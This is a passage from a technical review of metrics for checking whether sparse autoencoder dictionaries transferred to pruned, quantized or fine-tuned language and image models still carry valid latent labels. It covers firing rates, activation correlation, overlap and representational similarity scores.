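Simon and colleagues offer a mechanism that may explain part of the Gemma result. They trained dictionaries with identical settings on different networks and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. The cause was the average activation μ. With encoder row w, and leaving out the bias, a latent's input to the firing rule is

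w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same on every token, and only the second depends on the text. A latent never fires if its first term is large and negative, and fires on every token if that term is large and positive.

Simon and colleagues studied dictionaries in training, but the same arithmetic applies to a frozen one. If the average activation moves from μ to μ′, the latent's input changes by w · (μ′ − μ) on every token. Suppose a dead ReLU latent has inputs between −3 and −0.2 on the source model. A shift of 0.5 makes it fire on some tokens, with activations of at most 0.3. A shift of 4 makes it fire on every token. A negative shift could kill latents that were working.

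A tester can check for this by subtracting μ′ − μ from the new activations and counting again. If the old rates return, a constant offset caused the change. Simon and colleagues found that centring at the start of training cut dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3.

### L0 on pruned models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* measured L0 when it applied Google's frozen dictionaries to pruned Gemma models. These dictionaries use JumpReLU, so their L0 could change.

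| Weights removed | Gemma 3 1B: FVU | Gemma 3 1B: L0 | Gemma 2 2B: FVU | Gemma 2 2B: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| 30%, magnitude | 0.024 | 10.0 | 0.369 | 52.9 |
| 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | 0.533 | 57.9 |
| 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 10.4 | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 0.373 | 111.9 |

In Gemma 3 1B, removing half the weights by magnitude cut L0 from 11.4 to 4.5, while the fraction of variance unexplained was still only 0.077. Someone who looked only at reconstruction might accept this dictionary, although it used fewer than half as many latents per token. The paper suggests that many latents became inactive. L0 alone can't show this, because the same fall would occur if every latent fired about 60% less often.

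The direction of a change in L0 also does not indicate the amount of damage. In Gemma 2 2B, magnitude pruning at 30% and Wanda at 50% left almost the same reconstruction error, but L0 fell by 41% in one case and rose by 25% in the other. Increasing magnitude pruning from 30% to 50% raised the error sharply but moved L0 slightly back towards its original value. A large change in L0 in either direction is a reason to investigate, but an unchanged L0 is only weak evidence that the dictionary still works.

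L0 is a sum of activation rates, so it also reflects frequent latents much more than rare ones. This matters because the paper reports that pruning affects the two groups differently. It compares native dictionaries trained before and after pruning, and counts a latent as surviving if its direction has a close match in the other dictionary. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth.

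This comparison may be flawed. Dictionaries from before and after light pruning shared 50% to 80% of their latents, while dictionaries trained on the same model from different random weights shared fewer than 4%, which suggests that the dictionaries compared across pruning started from the same random weights. Rare latents get fewer training updates, so they may match partly because they stayed near their starting points. Duan's test avoids this problem by using one frozen dictionary, and frequent latents were also more likely to change in that test, under both pruning and quantization.

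### Broader firing in adapted image models

*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested three combinations: the original CLIP with a general-purpose dictionary, CLIP adapted with LoRA and the same dictionary, and the adapted CLIP with a dictionary trained on its own activations. Reusing the general-purpose dictionary became less reliable as the images grew less like those in ImageNet. Sparsity, use of latents, reconstruction error and classification accuracy all got worse, and latents became less specific to single classes of image. Training a dictionary on the adapted model recovered much of the loss. Because the damage grew as the images became less like ImageNet's, some of it may come from the new images rather than the new weights.

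The paper also found that a common way of scoring latents, based on the images that activate them most strongly, can miss this damage. A latent's score can stay high while it begins to fire on many unrelated images. The paper's own score penalizes this broad firing. Anyone who writes or checks labels from top examples can miss it too, but a rise in the latent's firing rate would reveal it.

Adaptation does not always change latents much. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* found that latents' values changed only slightly in CLIP models adapted by learning new prompts. Concepts already present in the original model explained most of the improvement on common tasks.

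### Whether a dense latent is a fault

Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents reflect something real in the model. They took a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and deleted the directions covered by its dense latents from the activations. A new dictionary trained on the remainder learned almost no dense latents. Deleting the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the density came from the model's activations and was not an artifact of training.

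Most of the densest latents form pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't take a negative value, so the dictionary needs two of them to represent both ends of one scale. After a transfer, a small shift along that scale could make one latent activate more often and its partner less often without changing what the pair represents.

Sun and colleagues identified several roles for dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some fire on nouns, verbs and other content words, and some promote next tokens beginning with a certain letter. One pair closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token. These explanations cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

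Some latents may have no fixed meaning. One seemed to track facts about casinos in one text and healthcare in another. The researchers amplified such latents while the model generated text, then asked a language model to match the output to passages on which the latents had fired. It answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A label written from many texts would fit such a latent badly even on the source model.

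There is also evidence that dense latents often have poor labels. Smith and colleagues found that label scores fell as firing rates rose, at every sparsity level they tested. In a dictionary with k = 100, Anthropic found dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most seemed uninterpretable. Dense latents at lower k looked less worrying. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model of protein structure and found that almost no latent in a high-frequency band had a clear meaning.

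Smith and colleagues removed most dense latents by adding a training penalty on the square of each latent's firing rate, which made reconstruction slightly worse. They doubted whether this was an improvement, because the penalty might just split one uninterpretable latent into several that fire less often.

Dense latents are hard to label whether or not they represent something real, and their count means little without the source model's count at the same layer. In Gemma 2 2B, their share was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. Matching individual dense latents to those in a native dictionary is unreliable. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dictionaries trained from different starting points cover the same dense directions overall but divide them among different latents. The clearest warning in a frozen dictionary is a latent that was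 sparse on the source model and is dense on the new one, because its label was written from a much narrower set of text than it now fires on.

### Comparing each latent with its own earlier rate

The three types of token in the toy dictionary are equally common, so in the source model each latent fires on a third of the tokens.

| Change in the new model | French | Legal | Python | L0 | Labels now wrong |
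|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 | none |
| Swap | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 | French, legal |
| Rotation | 33% | 67% | 33% | 1.33 | legal |
| Broadening | 33% | 67% | 33% | 1.33 | legal |
| New direction | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 | none |
| All activations halved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | none, but no latent fires |

Broadening, which the earlier metrics did not detect, raises L0, and the individual firing rates show that the legal latent changed. The swap changes none of the counts, since no latent dies, L0 stays at 1, and each latent's firing rate is the same.

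The individual rates match after the swap only because French and legal tokens are equally common. Suppose instead that the test text is 50% French, 30% legal and 20% Python. After the swap, the rate of the latent labelled French falls from 50% to 30%, and the rate of the latent labelled legal rises from 30% to 50%. L0 is still 1, and the density histogram is identical because it contains the same three rates. Only comparing each latent's rate with its own earlier rate detects the change. Repeating that comparison on texts with different mixtures of subjects makes it less likely that the activations a latent loses and those it gains will cancel out.

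A latent's label can still be correct after its firing rate changes, because the latent may stop firing on some of its old text and still match the label on the rest. The label can also become wrong while the rate stays the same, as when the legal latent stops firing on contract tokens and starts firing on an equal number of recipe tokens. A tester can detect that change only by comparing the latent's values token by token.

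## Activation correlation, latent by latent

A latent can fire as often in the new model as in the source model, but on different text. To detect this, testers run the same text through both models, record the latent's value on every token, and correlate the two lists. Scoring each latent separately reveals a few failures that an average over the whole dictionary could hide.

### Correlation and overlap

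Let xₜ be a latent's value on token t in the source model and yₜ its value on the same token in the new model. The activation correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two:

r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xₜ − x̄)² · Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² ]

The sums run over all tokens, and x̄ and ȳ are the latent's average values in the two models. The correlation r is 1 if the new values rise and fall in exact proportion to the old ones, near 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the latent tends to fire where it used to be inactive. Scaling all of a latent's values by the same positive factor, such as doubling them, doesn't change r.

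The calculation should include tokens on which the latent is inactive. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models and correlated each latent's values between models. It kept the tokens on which only one model activated the latent, because dropping them would hide real disagreement.

Testers can compute r for each latent from five running totals, the sums of x, y, x², y² and xy, without storing all the values. Duan did this when comparing 16,384 latents on 500,000 tokens, which gives about 8 billion values per model.

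A related measure compares all the latents active on one token. If A is the set of latents that fire on the token in the source model and B is the set that fire in the new model, their Jaccard overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If both sets have k latents and share s of them, J = s / (2k − s), so the score is lower than the share of latents in common. For example, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports overlaps of about 0.6 between different language models that use a shared dictionary, with 32 latents per token. This means that about 24 of the 32 latents match. Random sets would score about 0.001. The same index can compare two texts in a single model, as *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does with sentences and their paraphrases.

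### The swap becomes visible

In the toy dictionary's source model, the latent labelled French has the values (1, 0, 0) on a French, a legal and a Python token. After the swap, its values are (0, 1, 0). Both lists have an average of 1/3, so

Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = −2/9 − 2/9 + 1/9 = −1/3

and each sum of squares is 2/3. The correlation is therefore (−1/3) / (2/3) = −0.5. The latent labelled legal also scores −0.5, and the Python latent scores 1. The table gives the results for the other breakages, with the overlap averaged over the three types of token.

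| Change in the new model | French | Legal | Python | Overlap | Labels now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | French, legal |
| Rotation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | legal |
| Broadening | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | legal |
| New direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| All activations doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| All activations halved | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 | none, but no latent fires |

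Reconstruction error, loss recovered and the total counts of active latents did not reveal the swap, but correlation does, and it identifies the two latents with wrong labels. On real text, where each concept is rare, the same failure gives a score near zero. If French and legal tokens each made up 1% of the text, the two latents would score about −0.01.

When a latent stops firing altogether, its values have no variance and r is undefined. Testers should count such latents as lost, because leaving them out would inflate the average.

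### Survival in quantized models

Duan used this test to check whether dictionaries still work after quantization. The quantization method scales the weights that feed each output of a layer, then rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid of about 250 points at eight bits or 15 at four. Duan applied frozen dictionaries to layer 4 of Pythia-70M, using 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500,000. Duan scored only latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the source model.

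Duan divides these latents into three groups:

- survived, with r above 0.9;
- degraded, with r from 0.5 to 0.9;
- damaged, with r below 0.5.

At r = 0.9, a latent's old values account for 81% of the variance in its new ones, and at r = 0.5 they account for 25%.

| Model and bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
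| Pythia-70M, 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0% |
| Pythia-70M, 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| Pythia-70M, 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| Pythia-70M, 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | 47.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

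Compressing Gemma to seven bits improved its text prediction, lowering perplexity by 5.6%, but degraded 18.7% of its active latents. Someone choosing a compression setting by perplexity would prefer this model to the original. The improvement held in five further samples, with perplexity falling by 6.3% to 6.7% in each. Duan suggests that the rounding may act as mild regularization but does not establish this.

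Absolute perplexity was very high, at 459 for the original Gemma, because the test split the text into blocks of 256 tokens and the model started each block without context. Duan repeated the test with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, which lowered the original's perplexity to 46. The seven-bit model was still 6.5% better than the original. The six-bit model went from 4.0% worse to 3.5% better, so the test procedure can change whether a model scores better or worse than the original.

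The survival figures also depend on the cutoff the tester chooses. In the six-bit Gemma, the median correlation was 0.903, so the typical latent was almost exactly at the cutoff. A slightly different cutoff would have changed the result a lot, so it would be wrong to conclude that half the latents had stopped working. In the six-bit Pythia, 80.1% of latents survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62.4% with 0.9 and 44.4% with 0.95.

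Survival depends even more on the layer, so a rate measured at one layer is a poor guide to another. When Duan repeated the Pythia test at layer 2, 99.95% of latents survived at six bits, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. At five bits, the figures were 94.7% and 38.0%. Duan took the layer 2 result as confirmation of the general trend, despite the large gap between layers. Both layers belong to the same quantized model, so perplexity was the same. Rounding errors probably build up as each layer adds its output to the residual stream, although the layers' different dictionaries could also contribute to the gap.

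### Which latents degrade

Duan found that four statistics from the source model could predict which latents would survive at six bits: how rarely a latent fires, its mean value, its peak value, and the ratio of peak to mean. The predictions had an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. AUC is the probability that the prediction ranks a random surviving latent above a random non-surviving one, so chance is 0.5. Peak value was the best single predictor. In Gemma, 5% of latents in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. In Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%.

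Duan's explanation is that rounding adds a disturbance of roughly fixed size, large enough to disrupt weak signals but not strong ones. However, some of the effect of peak value may come from the correlation formula, which gives large values much more weight. Suppose a latent has a value of 100 on one token and 2 on 50 others, and the new model keeps only the 100. The latent has lost 50 of its 51 firings, but r is 0.99.

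Rarer latents were more likely to survive when the other statistics were held equal. This is partly expected, because the mean includes tokens on which the latent is inactive, so if two latents have the same mean, the rarer one must fire more strongly. The peak-to-mean ratio also adds no information once the prediction includes the peak and the mean, so the four weights are hard to interpret separately.

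Duan then removed the smallest 17.5% of weights from the original Pythia model and the smallest 16.25% from the original Gemma model, so that each model's perplexity roughly matched that of its six-bit version. The sets of latents that failed to survive the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. If the methods affected latents independently, the overlaps would be about 0.24 and 0.37.

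Pruning affected more Gemma latents than quantization did (61.4% compared with 48.7%), so an overlap of 0.79 is close to the highest possible and implies that nearly every latent that failed under quantization also failed under pruning. A tester could therefore use the source model alone to identify the latents most at risk, and check their labels first after either kind of compression.

### Feature drift in chat models

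Correlation and overlap can also be low when a developer has deliberately changed the model's behavior. Galichin and colleagues argue that chat tuning mostly reuses the base model's features in new contexts, which they call feature drift. Their frozen dictionaries covered three depths in each of six base models and had 65,536 latents, with 100 firing on each token. On the chat models, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was only about 7% to 9% higher than in the comparison runs.

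To see which latents were responsible, they ran 10 million tokens of ordinary web text through each base model and its chat version. They kept only the tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the Jaccard overlap between active latents was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each model had 100 active latents per token, so the two shared roughly 18 to 67.

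They also divided the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. In a case study of refusals, they found that some latents from the base model's dictionary had begun to respond to harmful requests in the chat model and helped cause its refusals.

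These results are good evidence that many latents fire differently on the selected tokens, but weaker evidence about the dictionary as a whole, because the team chose tokens that had changed. If the overlap were 0.3 on those tokens and 0.8 on the other 85%, the overall average would be about 0.73. The selection also makes the error ratio look better, because it makes the distance in the denominator large.

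Galichin and colleagues recognise that a low overlap could mean the dictionary represents the chat activations poorly, but they reject this explanation because FVU rose so little. However, the FVU figures are averages over all tokens in a set of conversations, while the overlap comes from the most changed tokens in web text. To rule out poor representation, they would need the FVU on those same tokens.

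Weak latents could also account for much of the low overlap, because the Jaccard formula counts every active latent equally. If a token had 100 active latents and all but the 30 strongest were replaced, the overlap would be 30/170, or 0.18, but the reconstruction might change very little. In the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained, the strongest 59 or so of the 128 active latents explained 74.6% of the variance, while all 128 explained 80.3%. Weighting the overlap by the latents' activation values would show how much of the change involves strong latents.

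*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports an overlap of 0.78 between an original and a fine-tuned image model. Some of that overlap is due to the training method, which penalised changes in which latents fired. Reconstruction was mediocre, with an FVU of 0.25, so overlap and reconstruction can lead to quite different judgments of the same transfer.

Galichin and colleagues found a change in firing but did not re-score any labels, and a latent's firing can change while its label stays true. The labels of the harmful-request latents have plausibly gone out of date, but the overlap figures alone don't show how many others have.

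### Low correlation with a true label

A small change in a latent's input can switch the latent on or off if the input is close to the threshold. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, ten of them legal, and the legal latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5. In the source model, the latent's input is 0.55 on five of the legal tokens and 0.45 on the other five. In the new model, the two groups swap values. The input is zero on the other 90 tokens in both models.

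The latent fires on five legal tokens in each model, but never on the same ones, so its correlation is −0.05. Duan's thresholds would class it as damaged, but it still fires only on legal text, so its label is as accurate as before. Its inputs before the firing threshold have a correlation of 0.98, so they have changed little. In the toy swap, however, the inputs have the same low correlation as the latent's values. Comparing correlations before and after the firing threshold can therefore help to distinguish small shifts near that threshold from a real change of meaning.

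Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, measured how much this kind of switching contributes. Yeung compressed stored activations from GPT-2, leaving the model unchanged, and passed both versions through one frozen TopK dictionary. With a crude four-bit format, the average correlation fell to 0.84. Among latents with a correlation below 0.9, a median of 84% of the squared difference came from tokens on which the latent fired in only one version.

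Yeung also measured how far each latent was from gaining or losing its place among the k largest, and combined this with the typical size and direction of the compression error. For 11 milder formats, the combined measure predicted how latents would rank by loss of correlation, with a median rank correlation of 0.98. No single statistic, such as firing rate or peak value, did better than 0.83. Many low correlations may therefore come from latents that were already close to the cutoff.

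This sensitivity helps explain why latents can change a lot when activations barely change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations stayed closely aligned after fine-tuning, but the cosine similarity of the latent vectors fell as low as 0.557.

Averaging the correlations also removes much of their value. Yeung ranked 15 ways of storing or computing the activations, once by average correlation and once by the plain distance between original and altered activations. The two rankings predicted equally well how many latents a newly trained dictionary would recover. The correlations are more useful for choosing individual latents to inspect. For each one, the tester can read the tokens on which it fires in only one model and see whether they fit its label.

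### High correlation with a wrong label

A high correlation is evidence only about the kinds of text in the test. In the toy broadening example, the legal latent begins to fire on Python, but its correlation is still 1 if the test contains only French and legal tokens. A test on Duan's Wikipedia text would likewise miss most new firings on refusals or conversations.

A latent can also gain a new meaning that does appear in the test and still score above 0.9. If a rare latent always fires at the same strength, its correlation is approximately

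r ≈ s / √(n₁ n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens on which it fires in the source model and the new model, and s is the number they share. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 legal tokens in the source model. In the new model, it fires on all of them and also on 230 tokens from recipes. The correlation is about 1,000 / √(1,000 × 1,230) = 0.90, just high enough to count as survived, although nearly a fifth of the latent's firings no longer fit its label. If it fires more weakly on recipes, it could add many more such tokens before its score fell below 0.9.

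A latent mislabelled from the start, such as the Dart latent labelled as web development, can also have a perfect score, because correlation compares a latent with its own past behaviour and does not use the label.

Yeung provides some evidence that latents with more highly correlated activations also have more similar meanings. Yeung matched latents in the original dictionary with their closest counterparts in dictionaries trained on compressed activations or from a different random start. Pairs with a correlation above 0.9 shared 64% to 85% of their 50 strongest contexts, while pairs below 0.5 shared 20% to 27%. Even pairs above 0.9 can therefore still differ in their strongest contexts. One pair with a correlation of 0.98 fired on the same "if you want to" phrases. In another pair, with a correlation of 0.47, the original latent responded to phrases such as "increase of", while its counterpart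 responded more broadly to "of" and "fall of".

Matched latents did not always have the same effect on the model's predictions. Yeung removed each latent's contribution and compared how the predictions changed. Among pairs with a correlation above 0.9, the share with closely matching effects ranged from 47% to 95%, depending on how the second dictionary was trained. A frozen dictionary fixes each latent's direction, but the new model's later layers may use that direction differently.

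Some training methods also inflate correlation. SPARC, an earlier design for sharing a dictionary between models, lets all the models jointly choose which latents fire on a token. Ognev and colleagues found that its median correlation across models was 0.94 with this joint choice but zero when each model chose alone. In their own dictionary, the median fell from 0.90 to 0.79. A tester should let each model choose its latents separately, because people will use the dictionary that way on a single model.

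### Rare latents and sample size

Rare latents also need more text because a single token can decide whether they count as survived. If a latent fires on ten tokens in each model, the formula for rare latents gives a correlation of about 0.9 when nine of those tokens are the same and about 0.8 when eight are.

Duan and Yeung both avoid this problem by excluding latents that fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer. In Duan's sample of 500,000 tokens, this means each remaining Gemma latent fires more than 500 times. As with the counts of active latents, the drawback is that more than half of the Gemma dictionary goes untested.

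Small samples can also make latents look specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues counted a model as using a latent if it selected the latent on at least 0.1% of tokens, and they tested first 20,000 tokens, then 100,000. Of the latents that only one of the four models used in the smaller sample, 22% were still used by only one model in the larger sample, 36% were used by more than one, and 42% fell below the cutoff in every model. By contrast, 92% of the latents that all four models used in the smaller sample were still used by all four in the larger one.

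Individual scores can change even when the overall survival rate is stable. Duan's survival rate for the six-bit Pythia stayed between 60.7% and 62.8% as the sample grew from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, but some latents could have crossed the cutoff in each direction. To judge one rare latent, a tester can collect more text on its original subject, but should mix in other material, because text on that subject alone would not reveal new contexts in which the latent activates.

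### Keeping the tokens in step

Correlation is meaningful only if both lists of activations cover the same tokens in the same order. Yeung tested this by shifting one set of activations by one position, which reduced the correlation to between 0.15 and 0.38. An extra marker at the start of a chat model's input could cause the same error and make a working dictionary look broken. Comparing the source model with itself should give exactly 1, as it did for both Duan and Yeung, but this check can miss a shift that affects only the new model's input, so testers should also compare the tokens at each position.

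Comparing models that split text differently takes an extra step. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues group tokens until every model's group spells the same text, then compare the activations at the last token of each group. In 93% of cases, each group contained only one token. The method occasionally failed on long strings of digits and on scripts such as Khmer, which some tokenizers split into pieces smaller than a character. Latents for such text would have fewer matched tokens and less reliable correlations.

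## Representational similarity scores

A representational similarity score compares two models' activations, or two dictionaries, as wholes. It gives one number, where 1 means a perfect match, rather than a number for each latent as activation correlation does. Researchers designed most of these scores to test whether separately trained networks represent inputs similarly. A frozen dictionary needs a stricter match, because two models can represent the same information along different directions.

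### Four scores and the changes they ignore

Let xₜ and yₜ be the activations on token t in the source model and the new model. Token-wise cosine averages the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = average of (xₜ · yₜ) / (‖xₜ‖ ‖yₜ‖)

It ignores the length of each activation but responds to changes of direction. Both models' activations must have the same number of entries.

The next two scores use two matrices, X and Y. X has one row per token and one column per entry of the source model's activation vector, and Y is built the same way from the new model's activations. The tester first subtracts each column's mean from that column.

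Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search, each time using sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the results:

ρᵢ = corr(X aᵢ, Y bᵢ)

CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights, and p is the number of entries in the narrower model. The weights can undo any invertible linear map, so CCA is unaffected by rotation or by stretching along particular directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each model's activations to their main directions of variance, often keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA.

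Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that this formula amounts to comparing the dot products between every pair of tokens in one model with those in the other. Rotations and reflections leave dot products unchanged, so CKA ignores them. It also ignores a uniform change of scale, but not stretching along one direction.

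Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances instead of dot products:

RSA = rank correlation of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ over all pairs of tokens

It ignores everything that CKA ignores, as well as any change that keeps the distances in the same order.

Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA's invariances because two networks trained from different random starting points may learn equivalent representations that differ by a rotation. A score that counted the rotation as a difference would understate their similarity. In their main test, they trained ten identical image networks from different starting points and looked for each layer's most similar counterpart in the other networks. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for SVCCA and 1% to 11% for CCA, depending on how the correlations were averaged.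 The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the type of network used in language models, where all the scores passed the test.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves that when activations have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, any score unaffected by invertible linear maps, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), gives the same result for every full-rank set of activations. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a CCA score from 2,000 tokens would not show whether its activations are similar to another model's.

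### Why a perfect score can accompany wrong labels

The table shows these scores for the toy dictionary's breakages. The fourth column is token-wise cosine again, but computed on the lists of latent values instead of the activations.

| Change in the new model | CCA | CKA | Cosine, activations | Cosine, latents | Labels now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | French, legal |
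| Rotation | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | legal |
| Broadening | 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | legal |
| New direction | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1 | none |
| All activations halved | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | none, but no latent fires |

CCA is 1 in every row because the toy text has only three distinct activations, too few for activations with four entries. CKA is 1 for both the swap and the rotation, although both make labels wrong. With several tokens of each type, RSA would also be 1 for both, because neither changes the distances between activations.

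The reason is general. Suppose the new model's activations are y = Qx, where Q is a rotation or reflection. CKA is 1 whatever Q is. A latent with encoder row w now receives the input

w · Qx = (Qᵀw) · x

so it behaves as if someone had replaced its encoder row in the source model with Qᵀw. Its label describes the text that activates w, and Qᵀw may respond to something else entirely. In the swap, Qᵀw for the latent labelled French is the legal direction. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) makes the same point about joining two networks: a connection with the best possible CKA stays at that score under any rotation, but most of the rotated versions are useless to the network that receives them.

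Token-wise cosine avoids this problem because it compares the activations in their original coordinates. It falls to 1/3 on the swap. When computed on activations, it can't distinguish broadening, which makes a label wrong, from the new direction, which doesn't. When computed on latents, it can, because no latent reads the fourth entry. It still doesn't show which label failed, and rare failures barely affect the average. If French and legal tokens each made up 1% of the text and all other tokens stayed the same, the swap would lower the cosine only to 0.98.

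CKA also gives most of its weight to directions with high variance. If a new version of Qwen-2.5-7B kept the direction that holds more than 99% of its variance and replaced all the others with unrelated ones, CKA would be at least

0.99² / (0.99² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.9999

Almost everything that the dictionary's latents describe could change without a visible effect on the score.

### Stable activations and unstable latents

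*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, by Ruhaan Chopra, measured the token-wise cosine similarity of both activations and latents. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied Google's frozen dictionaries at three layers. The table shows the final results for the earliest and latest layers, using dictionaries with 262,144 latents.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
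|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

On MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity between the two models at layer 22 was 0.960 for activations but 0.557 for latents. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the latents.) If every active latent were equally strong, 0.557 would mean that the models shared about 56% of their active latents on a typical token. The activation cosine also didn't correctly rank the tasks by how much their latents changed. At layer 22, refusal training changed the activations slightly less than tool-call training did, but it changed the latents much more. This comparison is rough because each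 task had its own test text and the tool-call results come from only 13 examples.

Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.960 still differ by a vector 28% as long as either one. If activations share a large average, their cosine can be this high even when their text-specific parts are unrelated. Suppose every activation is the sum of one fixed vector of length 10 and a text-specific vector of length 2 at right angles to it. Two tokens whose text-specific vectors are at right angles to each other would still have a cosine of 100/104, or 0.96. Chopra did not subtract the average or report the cosine between unrelated tokens, so it is unclear how much of the text-specific part was preserved.

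Small shifts near the JumpReLU thresholds may have lowered the latent cosine without making any label false, just as they can lower activation correlation. Suppose two latents have thresholds of 0.5 and directions at right angles. If their inputs change from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55), the first latent turns off and the second turns on, so the latent vectors have a cosine of 0 even though the activations have a cosine of 0.98.

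This objection probably explains only part of the fall. Cosine gives strong latents more weight than weak ones. If the latents that stayed on kept their exact values, the ones that switched would need to hold about 44% of the latent vector's squared length to produce a cosine of 0.557. The latent cosine also kept falling during training, which a fixed amount of numerical noise would not cause. It fell from 0.740 after 400 MultiNLI examples to 0.557 after 2,000, while the cosine of the activations fell only from 0.971 to 0.960.

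The study lacks a noise floor, which is the latent cosine after a change that should not affect what the latents mean, such as brief further training on the model's original kind of text. Without one, it is hard to judge whether a cosine of 0.874 at layer 7 reflects a serious change. The fall to 0.557 is good evidence that latents fire differently on the new task's text. It is weaker evidence about their labels, which Chopra did not re-score, or about how the latents behave on other text.

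Chopra used the old labels to describe what had changed. The method moved the original activations along the main directions of change, found the latents that switched on or off most often, and had a language model sort their labels into seven categories. For MultiNLI at layer 22, 40% of these labels were about code, although the task involves none. That is only four latents, because the method took ten for each unusually disruptive direction and found one such direction here. The same rule weakens the paper's conclusion that safety training mainly affects earlier layers. That conclusion is based on 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but these totals show only that the method selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

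### Comparing two dictionaries

Similarity scores can also compare an old dictionary with a native one if each row of the matrix is a latent's decoder direction instead of a token's activation. This is pointless for a frozen dictionary, because its directions are the same in both models.

Tokens come in matching pairs, but latents in separately trained dictionaries do not. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with a matching step:

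1. Run the same text through both models and pair each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or special markers, and pairs whose strongest tokens have no word in common.
3. Keep only one-to-one pairs, and put their decoder directions in the same order in two matrices.
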